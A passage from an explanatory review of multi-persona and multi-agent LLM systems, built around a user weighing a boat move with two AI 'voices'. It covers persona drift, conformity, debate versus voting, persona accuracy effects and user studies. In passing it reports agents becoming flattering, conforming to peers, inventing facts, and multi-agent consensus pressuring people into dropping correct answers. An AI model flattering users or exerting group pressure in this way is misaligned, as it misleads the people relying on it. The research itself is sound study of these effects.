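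The researchers counted words in categories such as positive emotion and sadness, and trained a simple classifier to predict the writer's personality from the counts. It was right 98.5% of the time for stories the agents wrote alone, but only 66% of the time for stories they wrote after reading the other type's work. The creative agents adapted more, starting to use more words for sadness and other negative emotions, which had been typical of the analytical agents.

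Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical agents adapted less because their prompt described them as closed to experience. If so, a developer can unintentionally make one character more influential than another. A Traveller described as warm and open might gradually take on the gloom of a Saver described as stubborn, while the Saver stayed the same.

The experiment covers only one turn in one direction, and part of the effect may come from the subject matter. An agent that has just read a sad story will probably write about sad things, whatever its personality. The creative agents kept answering personality questionnaires consistently while their writing changed, so their self-descriptions did not reflect the change, as with the simulated ADHD students.

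### Where long conversations end up

If two agents talk for long enough, their conversation may reach an ending that depends more on the models than on the topic. Researchers call this ending an attractor, meaning a state in which a changing system tends to settle. In an extreme example from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, at least 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words.

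Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for milder versions of this in debates. They assigned one agent to support a controversial proposal and another to oppose it, and let them talk for 20 turns. They ran these debates on 20 topics, first between two copies of the same model and then between different models. To compare replies across topics, they converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

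Debates between copies of one model started out alike but ended in a region typical of that model. This also happened without assigned sides. To see how far a different partner moved a model, Ko and Geiping compared three endings. Write $s_A$ for where model $A$ ends when it debates a copy of itself, $s_B$ for the same with model $B$, and $m$ for where $A$ ends when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is

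$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means $A$ ended no closer to $B$'s usual region than when it talked to itself, and 1 means it moved all the way there. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67.

These values probably overstate the partner's influence. Because $s_A$ appears in both differences, ordinary variation from one conversation to the next makes $\alpha$ positive even if the partner has no effect. If such variation were the only difference between two models' endings, $\alpha$ would be about one half.

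The traits that agents picked up from their partners are more convincing evidence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when they talked to copies of themselves. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. If one of these models plays one of Ana's voices, an argument between the voices could turn into a discussion of how well they are arguing, or into an exchange of compliments.

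Ko and Geiping also had the agents rate their own stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had been given, and some GPT opponents came to favour the proposal. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own typical level of support. This is further evidence that a model's defaults influence the characters it plays, although the differences between models suggest that characters don't inevitably move towards neutral.

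If Ana's voices reach a compromise after 20 turns, she can't tell from that one conversation whether their arguments led to it. A developer could rerun the conversation with different arguments, or with Ana's facts changed so that the boat is plainly a bad idea. If the voices still arrive at "try it for a summer and keep the flat", the model probably produces that compromise whatever the arguments or facts are.

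### Which changes count as persuasion

One character persuades another when the content of what it says changes the other's opinion and the other still speaks for its own side afterwards. An agent that echoes the other character or claims another identity has switched sides or roles, so it hasn't been persuaded. Characters can also borrow each other's wording without changing their opinions, though Ana may then be unable to tell her voices apart. A compromise isn't persuasion if the characters would have reached it whatever the arguments were.

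Conformity is the difficult case because other people's opinions can be good evidence. If four surveyors independently judge a hull to be sound, a fifth who disagrees has reason to look again. But agreement among agents that share a model is weak evidence, as with the boat's resale price, so the Saver should respond to their reasons rather than to their agreement.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents first answered multiple-choice questions alone. On questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: reconsidering without seeing the others' answers, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and reasons. The experiment covered 5,200 agent-question pairs. In the table, the second row excludes agents that changed their answers when they reconsidered alone, and the third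 also excludes those that changed after seeing only the others' answers.

| What the agent saw | Changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the others | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Their answers and reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The largest group of changes, 37% of all pairs, occurred without influence from others. A study without that control would have attributed many of them to the discussion. The size of this group depends on the wording of the prompt. On another set of questions, inviting an agent to reconsider produced about twice as many changes as asking it to answer again.

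The last row is the closest to persuasion, since these agents did not change their answers until they saw reasons. But only 146 of these 487 changes led to the right answer. Another 166 led away from it, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. A change made in response to an argument can therefore still be a mistake, so a good test must also vary the quality of the arguments. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) distinguishes following a majority to a better answer from following it to a worse one. That works for tasks with scores, but not for questions without an answer key, such as whether Ana should sell her flat.

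For the Saver, a developer could instead extend the earlier test that separates persuasion from giving way, this time varying what the Traveller says and then asking the Saver privately for its view. Suppose the Saver's remaining objection is that the flat would bring in no income if Ana kept it and moved onto a boat she had rented for a year. The Traveller could

- say nothing, while the orchestrator asks the Saver for its view again;
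- state that the Saver should drop its objection, without giving a reason;
- add a reason that has nothing to do with income, such as how peaceful the canal is;
- add that Ana has found a tenant, which she mentioned earlier;
- add that Ana has found a tenant, although she never said so.

Here the private question should be whether the Saver still objects to the rental plan. Let $n$, $c$, $i$, $r$ and $f$ be the shares of runs in which it drops the objection, in the same order. Then

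$$c - n = \text{conformity}, \qquad r - i = \text{persuasion}, \qquad r - f = \text{checking}$$

A good Saver would have a small first difference and two large ones. The false claim about a tenant matters because language models invent facts, as MIND's devil did with its exam. The Saver can check this claim against Ana's own lines, which are in its transcript. The developer should also ask the Saver whom it speaks for, so that a Saver that has started working for the Traveller isn't mistaken for one that has been persuaded.

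Tracking the result is easier if the agent's views are written down. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) lists an agent's beliefs in its prompt. The Saver's list of open objections could serve the same purpose. The program stores who said each line, so the orchestrator could let the Traveller raise any argument but mark an objection as answered only when the facts behind that argument come from Ana. If the Traveller brought up a tenant Ana had never mentioned, the Saver would have to ask her about it.

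## Whether different characters give better or more varied answers

Keeping the Saver and the Traveller distinct takes a developer a good deal of work, and each line they speak requires another call to the model. Ana could instead ask a plain assistant for the arguments on both sides. The characters might still be worth the extra work if they gave her more accurate answers or a wider range of things to consider. These two benefits need separate tests, because ten different answers may help Ana when she asks what could go wrong with her plan, but when she asks how fast narrowboats lose value, she only needs one correct answer.

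### One expert

The advice to start a prompt with "Act as a doctor" or "You are an expert in maths" spread soon after ChatGPT appeared, and some early research supported it. Kong and colleagues (2023) reported that playing a role improved models' reasoning, but Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. Later researchers have mostly tried to explain why these results conflict.

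*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert persona raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. As an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, playing even more specialised experts, got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

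Some of the gains may have come from hints in the personas. Another model wrote the specialised personas after reading each question, so a persona such as "an expert in Minoan civilization" also gave the tested model a hint about the topic. The gains were small, averaging 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for each step towards a more specialised expert.

Details irrelevant to the task could do more harm. The researchers gave the models only a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, such as green. For each task, they compared a model's lowest score across 12 names, or across six colours, with its score without a persona. The lowest score was significantly below the score without a persona in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and some drops reached almost 30 percentage points.

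Picking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem. If names made no difference and each had a one-in-forty chance of looking significantly worse by luck, at least one of the 12 would do so about a quarter of the time. Luck can't explain a rate of 59%, though, and names and colours also lowered accuracy on average.

The Saver's prompt consists mostly of such details, since a dry manner and a bad year with the rent have nothing to do with boat prices. A developer could avoid the risk by sending Ana's factual questions to the model without a persona, then giving both characters the answer to discuss.

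In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas hurt performance when the model had to recall facts and helped when the form of the answer mattered. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks that another model scored out of 10, personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the score for coding by the same amount.

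In one example, Hu and colleagues asked a model for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model correctly answered 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, but they did not test this directly.

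Most of these models were small or are now old. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including three more recent commercial ones. The researchers took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline on heart failure. They made a second version of each request without the role and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, when the role was present.

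| What Ji and colleagues scored | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims about the subject | +4.5 | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| Depth expected of an expert | +7.7 | −0.2 | +10.5 |
| Complete, usable result | +10.2 | −4.7 | +3.9 |
| No unsupported names, figures or citations | +0.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Checkable instructions followed | −20.1 | −17.0 | −29.3 |

The last row is the most reliable because a program checked those instructions, while a language model scored the rest. All eight models followed fewer instructions with a persona, though this may be because more elaborate answers gave them more chances to break a rule. The result matters for systems with several characters because an orchestrator may depend on replies in a fixed format.

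Ji and colleagues also conclude that personas lead models to invent more specifics, but their figures barely support this. The score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell by at most 2.5 points in any model, and rose slightly in two.

Giving GPT-5.4 a persona made its answers deeper and more usable, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers barely improved. Because the benefit varied by model, developers need to test personas on the model they plan to use.

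### Several experts in one answer

Perhaps a persona helps more when others can correct it. Solo Performance Prompting, the best-known form of multi-persona prompting, has a single model write out a meeting of experts. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, designed it with three steps:

1. The model lists the participants that the task calls for, always including a leader named "AI Assistant".
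2. Each participant contributes what it knows.
3. The leader drafts an answer, asks the others for criticism and revises the draft until everyone is satisfied.

In one example, the model had to write a story that mentioned the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album. It invented a participant called "Jay Chou Fan", who named the song and later checked that the story included it.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task. In the first, the model wrote a story that had to include the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and was scored on the share of correct answers in the story. The second was a version of the game Codenames, in which the model gave a one-word hint and then, in a separate role, guessed which words the hint referred to. The third was a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The table gives the scores in per cent.

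| Method | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Draft, criticise and revise | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The meeting of experts came first every time. But GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-13b-chat, which Wang and colleagues also tested, did not benefit. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped, as if it were the user's turn to reply. Wang and colleagues conclude that only models as capable as GPT-4 can benefit, but three models are limited evidence for that claim.

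It is also unclear how much the characters contributed. Scores fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the invented participants with a fixed "AI Assistant" and "Expert", so the specific names mattered, but giving each participant a detailed profile brought no further improvement. This suggests that "Jay Chou Fan" worked mainly as a reminder to look up a particular fact. A prompt telling the model to list the facts it needed, recall each one and check them at the end might have worked just as well, but they did not try one.

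### The same computation without the characters

A meeting of experts also produces more text than a plain answer, and extra computation can improve accuracy by itself. For example, asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting, can do this. To show that conversation helps, a group of agents has to beat a majority vote that uses as much computation as the conversation. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

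In *PACE* (2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies of agents that communicate. The agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat repeated sampling. Across all comparisons with sampling or with a matched budget, the agents' accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 combinations of model and test. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a vote among the same agents' opening answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%.

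Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives two mathematical results that help to explain this. The first is that if every agent receives the same prompt, their messages to one another can't contain any evidence about the answer that wasn't in the prompt. Talking may still help a model make better use of the evidence in the prompt, but so may a longer chain of reasoning or a larger vote.

Agents that start with different evidence have information to share, as the Saver and the Traveller would if each held private facts about Ana, but they can fail to combine it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a multiple-choice question among agents, they debated and did worse than guessing.

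The second result concerns changes of mind. Let $p$ be the share of agents with the right answer. In each round, an agent that is wrong becomes right with probability $c$, and an agent that is right becomes wrong with probability $d$. The expected change in $p$ is

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

which is negative whenever $p > c/(c+d)$. Suppose that discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers per round and spoils 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 75%. A group that starts at 60% will improve, while one that starts at 85% will get worse, even though each wrong agent is three times as likely to change as each right one. The formula assumes that $c$ and $d$ don't depend on how many others agree, which is doubtful given the evidence on conformity.

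Debate sometimes beats majority voting when both use the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o inferred product attributes that a listing implied but did not state. Two agents debating for five rounds did better than a majority vote among ten separate answers, though the debaters had more text to read.

### Adding personas to a debate

None of these comparisons isolates what personas add. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) comes closest. It tested 23 open models in groups of three agents that debated for three rounds, producing nine replies, and compared the result with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. It then repeated the debates with a different persona for each agent. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

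| Task | One answer | Vote among nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

Debate did about as well as voting, and giving the agents personas cut debate's advantage over a single answer by more than half. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because the agents kept rereading one another's messages. Almost all the improvement came from the first exchange.

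Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unconventional characters, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and chose the three that each model represented as most different from one another. To check whether the result came from agents failing to understand each other, the researchers also tried trios that ranged from nearly identical to very different. The nearly identical trios did worst, losing 7.3 percentage points on common-sense questions compared with a debate without personas. Greater differences between the characters recovered a little of the loss on some tasks. The harm therefore came from having a persona at all. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that similar personas add similar errors, which a vote can't cancel out.

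More capable models lost less accuracy. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, the teams with personas beat the vote by 87% to 83% on academic questions and 91% to 89% on common sense. A strong model may therefore be able to play a character without losing accuracy, which would fit Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4. But each test had 100 questions, so the leads were four questions and two, too small to establish this.

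In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) tested agents with different personas on qualitative coding, in which researchers label passages of text by theme. Two agents labelled 579 passages from online maths tutoring, using eight categories such as encouragement and time management, and discussed any disagreements. If they still couldn't agree, a third agent decided. The first two agents were assertive, empathetic or neutral, in matching or mixed pairs.

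Mixed pairs took longer to agree in four of the six models, so the personas affected the conversation, but they had no significant effect on how often the final labels matched those of human coders. Borchers and colleagues also compared the agents' joint labels with those of a single agent in 432 combinations of model, category, persona and randomness setting. Of the 70 significant differences, 65 favoured the single agent. The other five all involved one model and one category.

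The accuracy measure was too coarse to show much. Most categories were rare, and an agent scored a match whenever it correctly left one out. Judging by how often the human coders used each category, an agent that never assigned any label would have matched them about 92% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the best result in the study. The measure also counted any reading that differed from theirs as an error, although a different character might usefully offer a second reading of an ambiguous remark.

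### More ideas or more distinct voices

Brainstorming seems a fairer test for characters because it has no single right answer. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025), Straub, Khan and colleagues had pairs of agents suggest ways new technology could improve medical training. Some pairs were general assistants. Others combined a doctor with a virtual-reality engineer, a dentist with an app developer, or a doctor with a nurse. The agents produced 30 ideas per session, working separately, together, or separately and then together.

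Straub and colleagues conclude that dissimilar personas widen the range of ideas. Their main evidence is cluster purity. A program grouped each pair's ideas by meaning, and cluster purity measured the extent to which each group came from a single agent. The general assistants scored 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected if their ideas were indistinguishable. The doctor and the engineer scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

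That shows that the two agents had different ideas from each other, but not that together they had a wider range. Two agents could score perfectly if one talked only about gloves and the other only about headsets. The researchers' second measure, entropy, is better suited to the question. If a share $q_k$ of the ideas falls under theme $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

This measure is highest when ideas are spread evenly over many themes. By this measure, the general assistants' ideas were more varied. Combining both agents' ideas from the sessions in which they worked separately gives 3.15 for the general assistants and 2.75 for the doctor and the engineer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers sorted the general assistants' ideas into ten themes, for a maximum of 3.32, and the doctor and engineer's ideas into eight, for a maximum of 3.00. Relative to those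 maximums, the general assistants still score slightly higher.

Straub and colleagues interpret the narrower spread as greater depth, and the doctor's and engineer's ideas did receive higher marks for novelty and detail. But the graders were four GPT-5 agents, two of which also had the personas of a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer, and all the evidence comes from a single question. It supports the modest conclusion that personas make two agents easier to tell apart and direct each towards its own specialism.

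In Ana's case, a Saver that focuses on money will probably ask more searching questions about mooring contracts than a general assistant would. But if neither character's description mentions health, friends or winter, the pair may miss all three, while a general assistant might list them.

Agents with different descriptions may still think alike. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, trios of very different characters disagreed in their opening answers no more often than trios of near-copies. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested characters with different traits on puzzles that tempt people towards an obvious but wrong answer. In a check with 150 of these profiles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the tempting answer, though three other models in the study did make such mistakes. With a model like Sonnet, a Traveller described as impulsive may sound impulsive but reason as carefully as the Saver.

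*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models how likely various conclusions were, a question on which people differ widely. Giving the models different personas produced less variation than there is among people. Claude Opus 4.6, tested without personas, gave almost the same estimate in each of 30 attempts. If a model repeats itself this closely, a vote among 30 answers is no better than one answer, so a developer who wants variety needs another source, possibly personas. But agents that read each other's replies tend to converge, so the developer should collect each character's ideas before the characters talk.

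### Perspectives that nobody assigned

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and some include arguments between different perspectives without being instructed to. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of related models without reasoning training, on 8,262 problems. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning for four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them.

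After the researchers allowed for differences in length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and one who recalled similar reactions.

These may not be separate perspectives. The researchers count a phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict, but a person thinking alone might say the same. Kim and colleagues removed the names from transcripts of real debates and checked that Gemini could count the speakers. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show that Gemini would recognise a single thinker who changes their mind.

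There is better evidence that this style of reasoning helps, whatever we call it. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found an activation pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, the model questioned itself more, and its accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. They also trained a small model on the same game, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. It began asking itself questions and raising objections as it improved.

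In a further experiment, the researchers first trained small models on examples of reasoning written as either a dialogue between characters or a monologue, with the same problems and correct answers. After further training, a Llama model that started with dialogues reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for one that started with monologues. A Qwen model also learned faster when it started with dialogues, though a version that skipped this first stage eventually caught up.

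Assigned experts may add little to a reasoning model's accuracy, since these exchanges already take place before the answer appears. Hu and colleagues found a sign of this in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Any persona, even an irrelevant one, improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, and matching the expert to the subject did not clearly help further. But Kim and colleagues did not compare unprompted perspectives with assigned ones, so the two may still complement each other.

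Perspectives in a chain of thought also serve a different purpose from characters like the Saver. The model can drop a perspective after one sentence, once it has helped find an error, but the Saver has to remain for the whole conversation and hold a view that Ana can question.

### A comparison that could settle the matter

A developer who replaces a plain assistant with several characters changes both whether the agents have personas and whether they talk to each other. A fair test would try all four combinations on the same model with the same budget. Ferreira and colleagues report average scores for three of them.

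| | Separate answers, then a vote | Discussion, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| No personas | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Personas | Not tested | 81.9% |

The missing result, the score of agents with personas who answer without talking to each other, would help show what causes the harm. If they also scored about 82%, the personas would be making their individual answers worse. If they scored about 85%, the problem would be how the characters discuss, and a developer could keep the characters but have them answer separately.

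The budget should count everything the model reads as well as what it writes. Suppose that $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds and that each reads the others' latest messages. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, this uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the length of one answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. With three agents, three rounds and $r = 0.5$, the vote should include 15 answers instead of nine. Long persona descriptions would entitle it to a few more.

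The test should use a current model, questions it often gets wrong, and characters that suit the questions. It should also include characters with irrelevant descriptions, to show whether a suitable character matters or any change to the prompt has the same effect.

To measure variety, a researcher could adapt the test by collecting decisions like Ana's from a hundred people and producing three lists of considerations for each decision, using the same model and number of tokens for every list. The Saver and the Traveller, or similar characters, would write one list. Two agents without personas would write another. For the third, a single agent would write a list, then read it and add whatever it had left out. Judges who didn't know which method produced each list would remove duplicates, false claims and irrelevant points, and count the remaining considerations.

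The third list is the toughest comparison because it comes from asking for variety directly, without characters. If it contained as many useful points as the first, the developer would need a reason other than variety to build the Saver and the Traveller.

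## What talking with several selves does to the user

Ana might gain something from talking to both the Saver and the Traveller even if a single agent could list as many useful considerations. Hearing her wishes from separate voices might show her what she wants, but it might also wear her out or push her towards whatever the voices happen to agree on. InnerPond's users described some of each, but Jeon and colleagues had no comparison group, unlike experiments with AI-generated future selves.

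### Meeting yourself in thirty years

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each participant named a decision they were unsure about, gave two options, A and B, and said which they were leaning towards. They then described the career, family, finances and way of life they hoped to have in 30 years, uploaded a photograph and recorded themselves reading a paragraph aloud.

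The system used this to create an older self the participant could talk to. An image model aged the face in the photograph, another program animated it, and a speech service cloned the voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "future memories", a life story told by an older self who had taken one of the options, and then played that self in a spoken conversation. Someone considering medicine might meet themselves in a lab coat, with a clinic in the background. The researchers designed every story to show how the choice could turn out well, so participants who met two selves were comparing two good outcomes.

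The control group met no future selves. They thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to continue. Two groups each met one future self, who had chosen option A in one group and option B in the other. A fourth group met both selves, and a fifth met both and a third who had chosen option C, which the system had generated. For someone torn between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a love of teaching, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. Participants met their selves one at a time, and the selves never talked to each other.

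| Future selves | Change that Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted | Share of this group | Share of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The effects of a single self were marginal and did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other two differences did, but the numbers were small (13 of 38 people against 4 of 37, and 8 of 40 against 1 of 37). The published p-values of 0.015 and 0.019 match a test for a difference in one direction only. A test for a difference in either direction gives about 0.03 for both.

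The table's rows count different things, so they don't fairly compare two selves with one, even though two appear to have changed about twice as many minds. Someone who met both selves could count as changing in either direction, while someone who met only A counted only if they moved to A. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test two selves against one. Their regression, which counts any change of choice, gives coefficients of 1.57 and 1.83 for the single selves, 2.02 for two and 1.87 for three, all relative to the controls. With standard errors of about 0.8, the differences between these coefficients are too small to distinguish. The experiment is some evidence that talking to a future self makes people more likely to change their plans, but not that talking to several has a larger effect.

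The result for option C also has a simpler explanation. Nobody suggested a third option to the control participants, and one written line proposing the bioengineering job might have worked as well as a conversation with the professor.

Changing one's mind is not in itself a benefit, and no group improved significantly more than the controls on three measures that come closer to one: decisional conflict (how torn and uncertain people feel about a choice), sense of agency, and future self-continuity (the feeling of being connected to the person one will become). Future self-continuity rose in all five groups, by 0.36 points among the controls and 0.51 among those who met two selves.

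Even the effect on choices may come from extra time, because participants in the control group could move on whenever they liked, while everyone else talked for at least seven minutes. The researchers also recorded only what people intended to do that day, so nobody knows whether those who changed their choice acted on it.

### Voice, face or text

A text chat may be enough to strengthen people's sense of continuity with their future selves. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 69 people each talk to a simulated future self through a text chat, a cloned voice with a still portrait, or a talking avatar. Another 23 people talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face. After adjusting for starting scores, future self-continuity was 0.60 points higher with text than with the neutral chatbot, 0.76 higher with voice and 0.74 higher with the avatar. The three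 formats did not differ reliably from one another, but with only 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The format seemed to affect what people talked about. In the text chats, 52.6% of messages were about careers and business. Reflections on life and the future made up 18.7% of messages in text, 26.0% with voice and 31.1% with the avatar. If that holds for Ana, she may talk more about mooring fees when she types and more about why she wants to leave when she speaks. These are shares of messages, though, so a few talkative people could account for much of the difference.

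The two experiments used different controls, which may explain why a future self beat the control in this one but not in the other. Future self-continuity hardly changed in people who chatted with the neutral bot, but it rose in people who thought about their own decision. A personalised future self may help about as much as any exercise that gets people to think about their future.

### One adviser or several

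Experiments that compare one agent with several have mostly used advisers rather than inner voices. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people judged 50 cases with the help of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Depending on their group, they predicted a stranger's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

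People with three advisers did better than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one. Ratings of the advice as useful, confusing or burdensome did not differ with the number of advisers.

I would not expect the Saver and the Traveller to bring the same gain.

Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were small statistical models that made different mistakes, and GPT-4o only put their explanations into words. Two personas on the same language model, by contrast, share most of their mistakes.

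*What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (Hong, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study closer to Ana's situation, though it had only six participants. Participants worked out their opinion on an issue twice, once with a single assistant and once with an Interviewer, a Mentor and an Opponent who all replied at the same time. At least three valued a question or objection that interrupted their thinking. Three also found the separate replies hard to manage, and one said that answering a single speaker already took 70% to 80% of their attention. Another felt "publicly judged" when three characters responded to a personal topic, as if they had posted it on Facebook. Six participants are too few to show how common these reactions are, but an orchestrator could easily avoid the problem by letting one voice speak at a time, especially when Ana has just confided something painful.

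The main argument for several voices is that a single polished answer encourages people to stop thinking. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbots, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that several partial views would make users compare and judge for themselves. But much of their evidence that this kind of effort helps comes from chatbots with one voice. In one experiment they describe, with 94 university students, those who used a chatbot that asked probing questions got higher marks for their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. A user could get such questions from a single agent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about how people use several personas over time, and ask for direct comparisons with a single one.

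### When the voices agree

Several agents can also put pressure on a user simply by agreeing with one another. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) is the cleanest test of this because it kept the arguments the same regardless of the number of agents. About 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. A single agent presented all the arguments, while groups divided them among their members. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other.

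People who talked with three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away. The difference appeared when the topic was video games but not when it was cars. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did, although people felt more pressure to agree with them. Song and colleagues suggest that such open pressure made some people resist. People in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, which makes the comparison harder to interpret because younger people tended to be easier to influence.

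Some of the pressure came from the host, an agent that ran the discussion. One participant briefly felt like an outsider when the host remarked that the three agents all agreed. An orchestrator that sums up Ana's voices this way could have the same effect.

When several agents agree on a wrong answer, they can lead a user to give up a right one. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, people who had first given the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two of three advisers contradicted them, but 21% of the time when all three did. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The researchers did not assign agreement at random, so the wrong answer may also have looked more convincing in the cases where all three advisers erred.

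Ana may also watch one of her voices persuade another. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested a similar situation with 127 people and three GPT-4o agents. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, the two supporters switched to the opponent's side one after the other.

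On factual questions, opinions moved most when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. This measure counts movement in either direction, and some people became more opposed to the agents' position. Confidence changed more slowly when participants saw their supporters change sides, but by the end these participants had gained more confidence than those whose supporters continued to agree with them. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when no new evidence has been offered. On questions of value, the differences between groups were small and inconsistent.

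*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a related experiment in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. So if the Traveller persuades the Saver in front of Ana, she may become more confident about the boat without learning anything about it. Some of Lee and Lee's participants became suspicious when an agent switched sides without explanation, which is another reason for the Saver to explain why it changed its mind.

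### Risks when the voices are the user's own

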